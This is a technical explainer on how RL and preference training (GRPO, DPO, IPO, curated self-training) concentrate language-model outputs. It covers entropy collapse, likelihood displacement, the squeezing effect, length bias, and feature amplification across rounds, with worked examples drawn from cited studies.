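Policy entropy is H = −Σ p log p. Developers usually calculate it over the possible next tokens and average it over the positions in the answers. Its change after one update depends on which tokens gain. If each logit changes by a small amount δₐ, the corresponding probability changes by pₐ(δₐ − δ̄), where δ̄ is the average change under the policy. Putting this into the formula for H gives

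ΔH ≈ −Σ pₐ(δₐ − δ̄) log pₐ = −Cov(log pₐ, δₐ).

A policy-gradient step changes each logit by ηpₐAₐ, where Aₐ is the token's advantage, so

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log pₐ, pₐAₐ).

Cui and colleagues derived this relation in 2025. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain the loss of entropy under GRPO. Entropy falls when training mostly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%. Entropy falls by 0.071η if the common token earns 1 more reward than the rare one, and rises by the same amount if the rare token earns 1 more.

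Entropy can therefore rise while an uncommon feature spreads, as in the earlier list example. A developer who watched for falling entropy would miss the early spread of a rare word such as "goblin".

Cui and colleagues also found a link between entropy and performance, which Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, give as

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where R is the reward on held-out problems and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. According to this curve, a model gains reward as it loses entropy, and the gains stop at R = b − a, when no entropy remains. exp(H) has a simple interpretation as the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

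In *ReCo*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with ReCo, a variant that gives less weight to answers and tokens that are already likely. Average token entropy started at 0.605 nats, which is equivalent to choosing among 1.83 equally likely tokens. Under GRPO it fell to 0.157 by step 100 and 0.041 by step 580, while under ReCo it fell to 0.197 and 0.164 at the same steps. The final entropies are equivalent to 1.04 equally likely tokens with GRPO and 1.18 with ReCo.

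If Cui and colleagues' curve applied to this GRPO run, the run would have used up about 95% of the reward available from lowering entropy. The comparison with ReCo suggests caution. ReCo kept four times as much entropy, but it found at least one correct answer in 64 attempts on an average of 68.9% of test problems, compared with 65.8% for GRPO. ReCo's reward did rise more slowly during training.

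Part of the link between entropy and reward also has nothing to do with losing good alternatives. Huang and colleagues split the entropy over whole answers into three terms:

H = h(ρ) + ρH₊ + (1 − ρ)H₋.

Here ρ is the fraction of correct answers, H₊ and H₋ are the entropies among correct and wrong answers, and h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, which is at most 0.69 nats. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, entropy was usually several times higher among wrong answers than among correct ones. Suppose H₊ is 20 nats and H₋ is 60. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80% and neither of these changes, total entropy falls from 48.6 to 28.5 nats, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the entropy among correct answers, and add that rising accuracy alone cannot explain the loss of coverage that other researchers have reported.

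### When entropy and variety part ways

Entropy depends on the probabilities of choices, not on whether the choices matter to a reader. Ten independent, even choices between two synonyms add 6.9 nats to an answer's entropy, while an even choice between two ways of solving the problem adds only 0.69. A model could therefore drop one of the two methods and recover the lost entropy by varying one more word.

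Park and colleagues measured the variety of solutions by generating 16 rollouts per prompt with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and checking what share had a unique opening, defined as the first 300 characters. The share was near 1 before training. By step 580 it had fallen to 0.66 under GRPO and 0.95 under ReCo. In the smaller model, the methods differed most in the first two thirds of an answer, where the answer usually commits to a strategy. Token choices there were much closer to deterministic under GRPO.

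The openings could differ only in wording, so this measure may overstate the variety of methods. In a clearer example from the paper, all eight GRPO rollouts on a geometry problem used the same theorem, while the eight ReCo rollouts also included a solution with coordinates. All sixteen answers were correct, so a checker that graded only the answers would have rewarded both sets equally.

GRPO also shifted the distribution of correct solutions toward those the base model already favored. Park and colleagues found this by calculating how likely correct solutions from before and after training were under the base model. The shift fits the sampling cycle, in which an early lead determines which of several equally rewarded answers prevails.

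Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with *evolution strategies*, which don't reinforce sampled tokens directly. Evolution strategies add random changes to a model's parameters, score the altered copies and move the parameters toward those that did well. When a small model was trained on school mathematics, its token entropy on science questions fell substantially with GRPO but changed little with evolution strategies. Across three models trained this way, GRPO did worse than the untrained model in 15 of 18 comparisons at both 16 and 32 attempts per problem. Evolution strategies improved average results at these numbers of attempts, though they raised single-attempt accuracy less than GRPO did. A reward for correct answers therefore doesn't have to reduce entropy or coverage this much.

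Variety can collapse even when policy entropy stays constant. Tan and colleagues studied image generators that turn random noise into a picture over many steps. A preset schedule sets how much randomness each step adds, so training cannot change the policy entropy. But after reinforcement learning, the generated portraits and living rooms looked much more alike. Training had changed where each step was aimed, so different starting points now led to similar pictures. Language models have no such schedule, so the result is only an analogy for text.

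Lochab and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that a language model can remain uncertain about individual tokens while settling on a narrow set of final solutions. Their own results are consistent with this. They measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. This share averaged 0.182 with GRPO and fell to 0.154 when they added an entropy bonus. In the toy problem with 20 outputs, an entropy bonus kept the three correct outputs varied but also moved probability to the wrong ones.

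### Asking a model to choose at random

Asking for random choices is a simple way to see concentration in released models, because every permitted choice is equally good. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for random choices 200 times per task at a temperature of 1, which samples from the model's probabilities without sharpening them.

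| Requested choice | Most common answer | Share of answers | Share if choices were uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 3.8% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 50% |

When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o shifted to 37, which then made up 52% of its answers. Models from five other families also favored particular numbers on the 1–100 task (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1). GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its percentages don't show how concentrated the newest models' answers are.

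The model could state a distribution but fail to follow it. In separate tasks, Jang and colleagues gave it target probabilities and measured the *total variation distance* between the target and its answers (0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap). The average distance was 0.52 when the model made one choice per call, but 0.03 when it listed the probabilities or a set of examples in a single call. Raising the temperature helped little. For some targets, the log-odds between the two most likely answers were so large that a 70:30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, above the permitted maximum of 2.

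This pattern also appears without reinforcement learning. Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose instruction-tuned version used SFT and no RLHF, went from an average distance of 0.20 before tuning to 0.45 after it. The base models were already imperfect samplers, and tuning enlarged this existing tendency. When Qwen2.5 was further pretrained on code and other text without instruction tuning, its distance fell slightly, from 0.203 to 0.168. None of the comparisons measured whether training had rewarded particular numbers.

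OLMo 2 is an open model with a public checkpoint for each training stage, so the increase in distance can be roughly broken down by stage. Its average distance was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO added 0.090, slightly more than SFT and about three times as much as the reinforcement learning that followed. The sampling cycle in GRPO cannot explain the increase during DPO, because standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs.

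## Does DPO amplify features in the same way?

With ideal data, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy, so at β = 0.1 the 60:40 feature rises from 5% to 75% of answers under either method. Real DPO runs learn from a limited set of pairs, usually with one label each, so a feature can spread further than raters' preference for it would justify, and features that no label favored can spread too.

### From the tilt to a loss

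Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method by using the exponential tilt in reverse. RLHF starts from a reward and looks for the best policy. But any policy π that can produce the same answers as the reference policy is itself the best policy for some reward, namely

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term is DPO's *implicit reward*. It is positive for answers that have become more likely than they were under the reference policy, and negative for answers that have become less likely. Z(x) is impractical to calculate because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Let y_w be the chosen answer, y_l the rejected one, and h the amount by which training has raised the log of their probability ratio:

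h = log( π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) ) − log( π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ).

The implicit reward gap between the two answers is βh. Putting it into the usual loss for reward models gives DPO's loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(βh).

DPO multiplies the log-probability ratio between the policy and the reference model by β to get the implicit reward, so with a smaller β, the policy has to change more to produce the same implicit reward gap. The code never computes a KL divergence.

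For pairs that differ only in the 60:40 feature, let g be the feature's implicit reward gap. The average loss is −0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g), which is lowest at g = ln(60/40) = 0.405. At that point, the feature's log-odds have risen by 0.405/β, exactly as under the tilt. At β = 0.1, the feature's odds rise 58-fold, but a developer watching the average loss on these pairs would see it fall by only 3%, from 0.693 to 0.673.

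Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF share an optimum as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite, even when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. These rewards are often not finite when each pair has only one label.

### One label per pair

Suppose 80% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but only one rater compares them, and that rater picks A. In the data, A wins 100% of the time. The loss −log σ(βh) keeps falling as h grows, so a model that can fit this pair independently of other pairs will push B's probability toward zero. A larger β slows this but doesn't limit how far it goes.

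Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three possible answers, A, B and C, and one comparison for each pair. A beat both of the others, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every β they tried. They argue that RLHF is safer in practice because reward models tend to underfit such labels. Underfitting keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit the labels, although developers can stop training early.

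Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the loss with

(h − 1/(2β))².

This loss has a minimum at h = 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and then stops rising.

IPO amplifies a slight preference less than DPO does. For the 60:40 feature, the target for the change in log-odds is +1/(2β) in 60% of the pairs and −1/(2β) in the other 40%, so the average target is 0.1/β. At β = 0.1, the feature rises from 5% to 12.5%. DPO gives nearly the same result at β = 0.4, so for weak preferences IPO acts much like DPO with a β four times as large.

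Even under DPO, a feature that appears in thousands of pairs is partly protected from unlimited amplification. Responses with the feature are preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, so an infinite reward for it would fit the data badly. If the model cannot memorize individual pairs, the feature's reward gap settles at 0.405.

Memorization weakens this protection. In a linear model with one weight for the shared feature and a separate weight for each of many training pairs, the shared weight helps fit most pairs and the separate weights fit the exceptions. By the time the model separates every training pair by an implicit reward gap of about 5, the gap due to the shared feature alone has grown to about 1.2, three times what the labels justify. This is more likely with repeated passes through the same data than with a single pass.

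### What each update raises and lowers

For one pair, DPO changes the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−βh) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ].

The bracket raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The weight σ(−βh) is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order. It starts at ½ for every pair and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. At β = 0.1, it falls to 10% only when h reaches 22. That is a large change for a whole answer, but over 300 tokens it averages 0.07 nats per token. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

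The weights also explain why the 60:40 feature stops spreading. At first, all pairs count equally, so the 60% in which the feature won outweigh the 40% in which it lost. As the feature's implicit reward gap grows, the weight on the pairs it won falls and the weight on the pairs it lost rises. At a gap of 0.405, these weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so the upward push (0.6 × 0.4) equals the downward push (0.4 × 0.6).

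But the loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-Based Language Model Alignment* that losses of this kind don't determine the individual probabilities. If the chosen answer falls from 1% to 0.1% and the rejected one from 1% to 0.001%, their ratio rises a hundredfold and the loss improves. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

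### Likelihood displacement

The chosen answers' average log-probability can fall while the loss improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement* and demonstrates it with one prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and raised the probability of "Yes", among other words. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but there the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes".

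This happens because every token's logit depends on the same hidden state, a vector that summarizes the text so far. The logit is the dot product of that state with the token's own vector. Training with "No" as the preferred response and "Never" as the rejected one moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. As a toy example, place the words on a single scale of agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so a unit step in that direction changes the logit of "Yes" by +1, of "No" by −1 and of "Never" by −2. "No" gains on "Never", as the label required, but only the logit of "Yes" rises.

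Displacement is therefore worst when the chosen and rejected answers are similar. Razin and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the sums of the hidden states over the two answers, and this score identified the pairs that caused displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs prevented this fall, and worked better than adding an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. IPO, which limits the reward gap, produced similar displacement in the one-word tests, so limiting the gap does not solve this problem.

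Even a successful run is expected to take some probability away from the chosen answers, so it should be judged by which answers gain probability. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an earlier argument that explains the loss. If the reference policy already writes answers like the chosen ones in the same proportions, the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can't be positive.

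### The squeezing effect

Lowering a rejected answer can also concentrate probability on whatever the model was already most likely to write. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. A step of size η that lowers one token reduces that token's logit and raises every other token's logit by η times its current probability. The most likely token gets the largest boost. One large step, with η = 1, has these effects on four tokens:

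| Token | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.4% | 59.7% |
| B | 19% | 13.1% | 26.4% |
| C | 10% | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Lowering D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains more than ten, mostly from B and C. If we lower the common token A instead, its probability spreads among the other tokens.

At the first token where the two answers differ, the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, so raising one and lowering the other have equal and opposite side effects, which cancel. After that point, the preceding texts differ, so when training lowers a later token of the rejected answer, it doesn't raise a chosen token after the same text to offset the side effect. Because the model uses the same parameters for every text, this effect can reach other answers.

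DPO's pair weight does little to prevent squeezing at the start of training. The implicit reward measures change from the reference policy, so it is zero for every answer at first. Every pair therefore starts with a weight of ½, even when the model would almost never write the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, calls such answers "easy negatives" and finds that their weight often remains too large later in training.

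Ren and Sutherland found that running DPO for too long made even the desired answers less likely. Probability became concentrated on the answer the model gives when it always picks its most likely next token. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same pattern for programming. Chosen answers became more likely under SFT, but under DPO every type of answer the researchers tracked became less likely, and rejected answers and their variants fell the most.

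A feature can spread this way even if it isn't rewarded. If a model's most likely answer to many prompts opens with "Certainly!", squeezing makes that opening more common even if raters have no preference for it. The effect could also help explain why OLMo 2 got worse at making random choices during its DPO stage, but none of these experiments tested that or measured how often stylistic features appeared.

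### Length

The best-documented feature under DPO is length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets in which the chosen answers were slightly longer than the rejected ones. The averages were 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in the dialogue dataset, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the summary dataset. The tuned models' answers were about twice as long on average, and many were longer than almost anything in the data. A smaller β produced longer answers.

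Park and colleagues link the growth to the policy moving beyond the lengths in its training data, where the labels no longer constrain it. A rough calculation suggests that the ordinary tilt could produce much of this growth. To a first approximation, the tilt changes average length by the covariance between length and reward, divided by β. When preferences are slight, that covariance roughly equals the difference in average length between chosen and rejected answers. For the dialogues, the difference is 3.9 tokens, so the tilt would add 39 tokens at β = 0.1 and 78 at β = 0.05, enough to double the average. For the summaries, it would add 27 and 54 tokens to an average of about 37.

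Their remedy adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) inside the σ of the loss, where |y| is an answer's length and α is a constant. When the longer answer wins, this term already accounts for part of the result, so the policy learns less from that pair. With the term, models trained at β = 0.05 wrote answers about as long as ordinary DPO models did at β = 0.5. Their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were nearly 20% higher on dialogues and nearly 15% higher on summaries. They had also moved further from the reference policy in KL, so KL did not reliably indicate how much longer the answers had become.

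The loss may also favor length because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer contributes more terms to the gradient. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) corrected for this sensitivity and obtained answers 10–40% shorter, with better performance.

### Features that identify the author

Many recent DPO datasets contain answers that other models wrote. In one cheap recipe, a larger model writes every chosen answer and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one, so nobody has to judge them. If π_C is the larger model and π_R the smaller, the odds that the first of two answers is the chosen one are

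π_C(y₁)π_R(y₂) / [π_C(y₂)π_R(y₁)].

This is a Bradley–Terry model with reward log(π_C/π_R), so ideal DPO leads to

π ∝ π_ref · (π_C/π_R)^(1/β).

Any difference in the two models' habits now acts as a reward. If the larger model uses lists in 60% of its answers and the smaller one in 40%, the larger model's odds of using a list are 2.25 times the smaller model's. If lists are independent of the models' other differences, DPO at β = 0.1 multiplies the policy's odds of using one by 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300, even though no one expressed a preference for lists.

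*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily a model could exploit such differences. It shows that a single feature predicts the chosen answer with accuracy ½ + ½|p_C − p_R|, where p_C and p_R are the feature's frequencies in the two models' answers. In the list example, the accuracy is 60% regardless of the amount of data.

Real differences can be much larger. When Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the two answers, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset where a judge had ranked answers from many models. Two OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias, but formatting could still reveal which model wrote an answer. On school mathematics problems, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven formatting features for each of two model pairs. It reached an AUROC of 83% for one pair and 100%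 for the other, where 50% is chance.

The policies learned to tell chosen answers from rejected ones far more accurately with the single-pair data than with the judged data, but their benchmark scores improved less. OLMo 2 1B's average across four benchmarks rose by 4.8 percentage points with the judged data and fell by 0.14 points with the single-pair data. Curci and colleagues used a loss that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, so the factor of 3,300 does not apply to their runs. They also did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so the evidence that these differences caused the poor results is indirect. Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average score for three of the four models they trained.

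In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe two ways DPO comes to rely on an irrelevant feature, however large the dataset. Answers with the feature may win more often than they lose, or the feature may occur alongside qualities that make answers win. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on pairs in which the safe answer always won and usually contained more emojis, then tested it on pairs with the emoji pattern reversed.

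Their correction adds *ties*, which are pairs with the same content but different emojis, and picks each winner by coin flip. Because either answer is equally likely to win, training on ties pushes the implicit reward gap from emojis toward zero. With 500 randomly chosen ties, the model was right on 59.3% of the reversed pairs. With the 500 ties on which the original DPO model had the largest gaps, it was right on 68.4%. These accuracies measure which answer the model favors in a given pair, not how many emojis it would write itself.

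### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Developers can sample two answers from the current policy and have a person or a model compare them, instead of using a fixed dataset. This costs more because the new answers need labels, and it solves only some of the problems above.

| Problem | Do fresh pairs help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raters slightly prefer a feature | No | New labels contain the same preference |
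| Each pair has one label | Partly | Training need not return to a pair, but each label is still one vote |
| The policy rarely writes the rejected answers | Yes | The policy has just written both answers |
| Features identify which model wrote the answer | Yes | Both answers come from the same model |
| The data omit some answers | Mostly | An answer that becomes common will appear in later pairs |
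| Chosen and rejected answers are very similar | No | Two samples from one policy may be even more alike |

The third row fits Ren and Sutherland's explanation of why DPO works better on the model's own answers, but Razin and colleagues' analysis of displacement applies to both kinds of pairs.

Fresh pairs can also make a preferred feature spread faster. Raters reveal whether they like a feature only when one answer in a pair has it and the other doesn't. If a policy's answers have the feature with frequency p, such pairs make up 2p(1 − p) of those sampled from it, or 9.5% at a base rate of 5%. The share stays at 9.5% in a fixed dataset sampled from the reference policy, but with fresh pairs it reaches 50% once half of the policy's answers have the feature. If the reference policy stays fixed and preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum for the 60:40 feature is still 75%.

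Fresh sampling may also bring back the self-reinforcing cycle seen with GRPO. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) found that a model's hidden states for different texts often point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. Rewarding a sampled token in one context therefore tends to raise the probability of the same token in others.

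## Does training on a model's own outputs compound the effect?

Training a model on its own outputs compounds a slight preference when people or a reward model choose which outputs to keep. In the 60:40 example, selection alone can take the feature from 5% of answers to more than half in sixteen rounds, without any reinforcement learning. Copying without selection has weaker, less predictable effects. In a 2026 study of seven traits in language models, most stayed level or faded under repeated copying.

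Real pipelines often mix the two. DeepSeek used an earlier version of R1 to write much of the data for a later round of SFT, and OpenAI's goblins went through a similar loop. To see what copying does by itself, suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 5% of them with the feature, and a new model learns their frequencies perfectly. On average, the feature stays at 5%. Chance moves it up or down by about 0.7 percentage points in the first round, and if the process repeats for very many rounds, these changes add up until either every answer has the feature or none does. The chance that the feature takes over equals its starting frequency, so a feature that starts at 5% dies out 95% of the time.

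### Keeping the better of two answers

Now add selection. In each round, the model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, a rater keeps one answer from each pair, and the next model learns the kept answers perfectly. The answers are equally good apart from the feature, which wins 60:40. If the feature's frequency is p, both answers have it with probability p², and exactly one has it with probability 2p(1 − p). The new frequency is therefore

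p′ = p² + 0.6 · 2p(1 − p) = p(1.2 − 0.2p).

| Round | Feature's frequency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 16 | 52% |
| 21 | 75% |
| 30 | 96% |

An answer with a rare feature almost always competes with one that lacks it, so its chance of being kept is 60% instead of 50%. Each of the first few rounds therefore makes the feature about 1.2 times as common. As the feature spreads, its odds rise slightly faster, by a factor of up to 1.25 per round. After 21 rounds it reaches 75%, which is also its frequency at the KL-penalized optimum with β = 0.1. A developer who stopped after three rounds would see a rise of only about three percentage points.

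Reward share matters here, as it did for best-of-N. If the rest of the reward varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1, other differences often decide which answer the rater keeps. When only one answer in a pair has the feature, the rater then keeps that answer only about 57.5% of the time, so the feature initially grows by 15% per round instead of 20%.

### Choosing among more candidates

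*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the general case, in which a user picks one of K candidates. Its motivating example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures per prompt. Users ask for a larger version of the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects those favorites, so any model trained on JourneyDB learns from outputs that users have already selected.

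They assume that the user picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(r), which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. An answer's probability is then multiplied each round by the average of

K · exp(r) / (exp(r) + the sum of exp(r′) over the other K − 1 candidates).

While the 60:40 feature is still rare, this factor is 1.2 with two candidates and 1.33 with four. It approaches 1.5, the raters' odds, as the number of candidates K grows. In that limit, each round is an exponential tilt with β = 1. The tilts add up as they do when developers reset the reference policy after every round, so t rounds have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/t.

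Their main theorem describes how far this goes. Write a for exp(r), and let A be the highest value of a among the answers the initial model can produce. If each model learns the selected answers perfectly, then

average of a in the next round ≥ average of a now + ((K − 1)/K) · Var(a)/A.

The average can never exceed A, so its total rise over all rounds is finite. Each round's rise is at least a fixed multiple of the variance, so the variance must shrink to zero, and the average approaches A. If only the 60:40 feature affects the reward and there are two candidates, the theorem's lower bound on the rise per round is p(1 − p)/6, which is fairly close to the actual rise of p(1 − p)/5.

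The variance of the *reward* vanishes. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the initial model gives the highest-reward answers some positive probability, the process ends with only those answers, in their original proportions relative to one another. If only the 60:40 feature affects the reward, every final answer has the feature, but the answers vary in other ways as much as the initial model's answers that had it. If many qualities affect the reward, very few answers may share the top score, in which case much more variety disappears.

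The paper's experiments used toy data and images, so they illustrate the theorem but don't show how quickly a language model would change. In one, an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, generated 50,000 pictures per round, and the researchers kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in *any* class, some classes still became much more common than others, even though the reward didn't explicitly favor any of them. The classifier was more confident about those classes, so rewarding confidence favored them indirectly.

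### Adding original data

A developer can mix some original data into every round. Suppose a fraction s of the training data comes from the original source, where the feature has its base rate b, and the rest consists of selected answers from the latest model. The recurrence becomes

p′ = s · b + (1 − s) · p(1.2 − 0.2p),

and the frequency settles at the value of p for which p′ = p.

| Original data in each round | Final frequency, base rate 5% | Final frequency, base rate 0.1% |
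|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.2% | 0.12% |
| 20% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% |
| 5% | 75% | 74% |
| 1% | 95% | 95% |

The result changes sharply when original data make up about one sixth of the mixture. Above that level, dilution outweighs the 20% growth of a rare feature, and the base rate limits how common it can become. Below it, the feature grows until it is common enough for its growth to slow, so a feature that starts at 0.1% ends up almost as common as one that starts at 5%. With 10% original data, a feature that starts at 5% still needs roughly 30 rounds to reach 40%.

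Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for the whole distribution. If each choice is between two candidates and more than half of the data is original, the KL divergence from the original distribution stays below a fixed limit however many rounds follow. Selection still keeps the average of exp(r) above its starting value. In the image experiment that used the classifier's confidence as the reward, adding two real pictures for each selected one kept the ten classes about equally common, while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

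Keeping all the old data while adding a new batch each round shrinks the original data's share of the total, unlike a policy that holds that share fixed. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study this accumulation with normally distributed data in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. Without selection, accumulation prevents collapse, and the variance settles above zero. When a filter keeps the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance still falls to zero, but only as a power of the number of rounds.

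Growth as a power of the number of rounds can be extremely slow. In the 60:40 example with equal batches, accumulation raises the feature from 5% to only about 8% after sixteen rounds, and the feature would need around four million rounds to reach 50%. The older batches slow its growth because they were generated when it was rarer. Keeping the old data is therefore good protection against a slight preference for any realistic number of rounds, even though the theory predicts eventual collapse.

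### When preferences change or models share data

Raters may also come to like what they see most often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the selection model by moving users' preferences slightly toward the model's average output after every round. The answers users like best come to dominate the model's output when preferences are fixed, but when preferences change and there is no original data, any kind of answer can dominate if it starts out common enough and users' initial preferences are close enough to it. The model then produces almost nothing else, and users come to prefer that kind of answer too.

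In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% of the pictures in 20 rounds when simulated users initially preferred airplanes. When the users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. When real pictures made up 90% of each batch, all ten classes stayed near 10% whatever the initial preference. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough original data leads to a single outcome whatever the starting point. But at the experiment's settings, the theorem's condition would allow less than one part synthetic data in ten billion, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence than the theorem does that a practical mixture works.

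The choice of original data matters as well as the amount. When Wei and colleagues drew half of each batch evenly from the real classes, four classes they wanted to protect fell to between 5.9% and 7.7% of the pictures. When they gave those classes extra weight, a smaller share of real data, 33%, kept all four above 8%. For an overused word, the corresponding step would be to choose original answers in which it is especially rare.

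Models can also train on each other's outputs, which carries the preferences of one model's users into another model. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) simulated two image models, one whose users preferred warm colors and one whose users preferred cool ones. Adding 2,000 selected pictures to the first model's data raised its users' reward as long as no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the second model. With a larger share, the same addition lowered that reward, because many of the selected pictures now reflected the opposite taste. More selection can therefore spread a feature that a model's own users dislike.

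### What copying favors without a reward

Perfect copying leaves a feature's average frequency unchanged, but real learners have biases, and passing data from one learner to the next can magnify them. Researchers who study the evolution of human language call this process *iterated learning*.

Repeated copying amplifies the learner's bias, which may favor the feature or work against it. Suppose each new learner starts with a prior equivalent to ten answers, five of which have the feature. It then trains on 100 answers from the previous learner and produces the feature at the frequency found in all 110. If five of the 100 answers have the feature, that frequency is (5 + 5)/110, or 9.1%. The next learner starts with the same prior and trains on data at about 9.1%, so its frequency moves further toward 50%. After ten rounds the average is 33%, although nobody has rewarded the feature. With 10,000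 answers per round, the first round would raise the frequency from 5% to only 5.04%. A feature that started at 90% would fall toward 50%.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a general result that Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007. If each learner applies Bayes' rule to the previous learner's data and samples its beliefs from the result, the chain converges to the beliefs the learners held before seeing any data. A similar pattern appeared in an experiment in which each person in a chain learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person. The chains converged on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relationship the first participant had seen.

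Neural networks can do this too. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small networks each. The networks learned quantifiers, such as "at least three". Small networks learn a quantifier more easily if it is monotone. "At least three" is monotone because it remains true when more objects fit the description. Each chain of generations began with random quantifiers, and in many settings the later generations used almost entirely monotone ones.

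Guo and colleagues tested the idea on two 7-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. With LLaMA-2, a measure of English verb regularity rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and irregular forms became 43% less common. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" largely survived. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

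The sampling settings probably contributed to these losses. Guo and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens more likely, and kept only the most likely tokens that together reached 95% of the probability. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, the temperature lowers the second to 2.5%, and the cutoff then removes it. The next generation cannot learn the rarer token from these data, even though no rater rejected it. The temperature cannot be the whole explanation, because a separate measure of how systematically sentence forms matched meanings rose and then fell even at a temperature of 1, though it peaked later.

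A filter can counteract such drift if it measures something useful. When the researchers kept the 70% of passages that a larger model scored highest on question answering, consistency and summarization, verb regularity rose only to 0.71. The match between form and meaning started at 0.41 and ended at 0.48 with this filter, 0.31 without one, and 0.33 when a random 70% was kept, so the benefit came from the filter's criteria.

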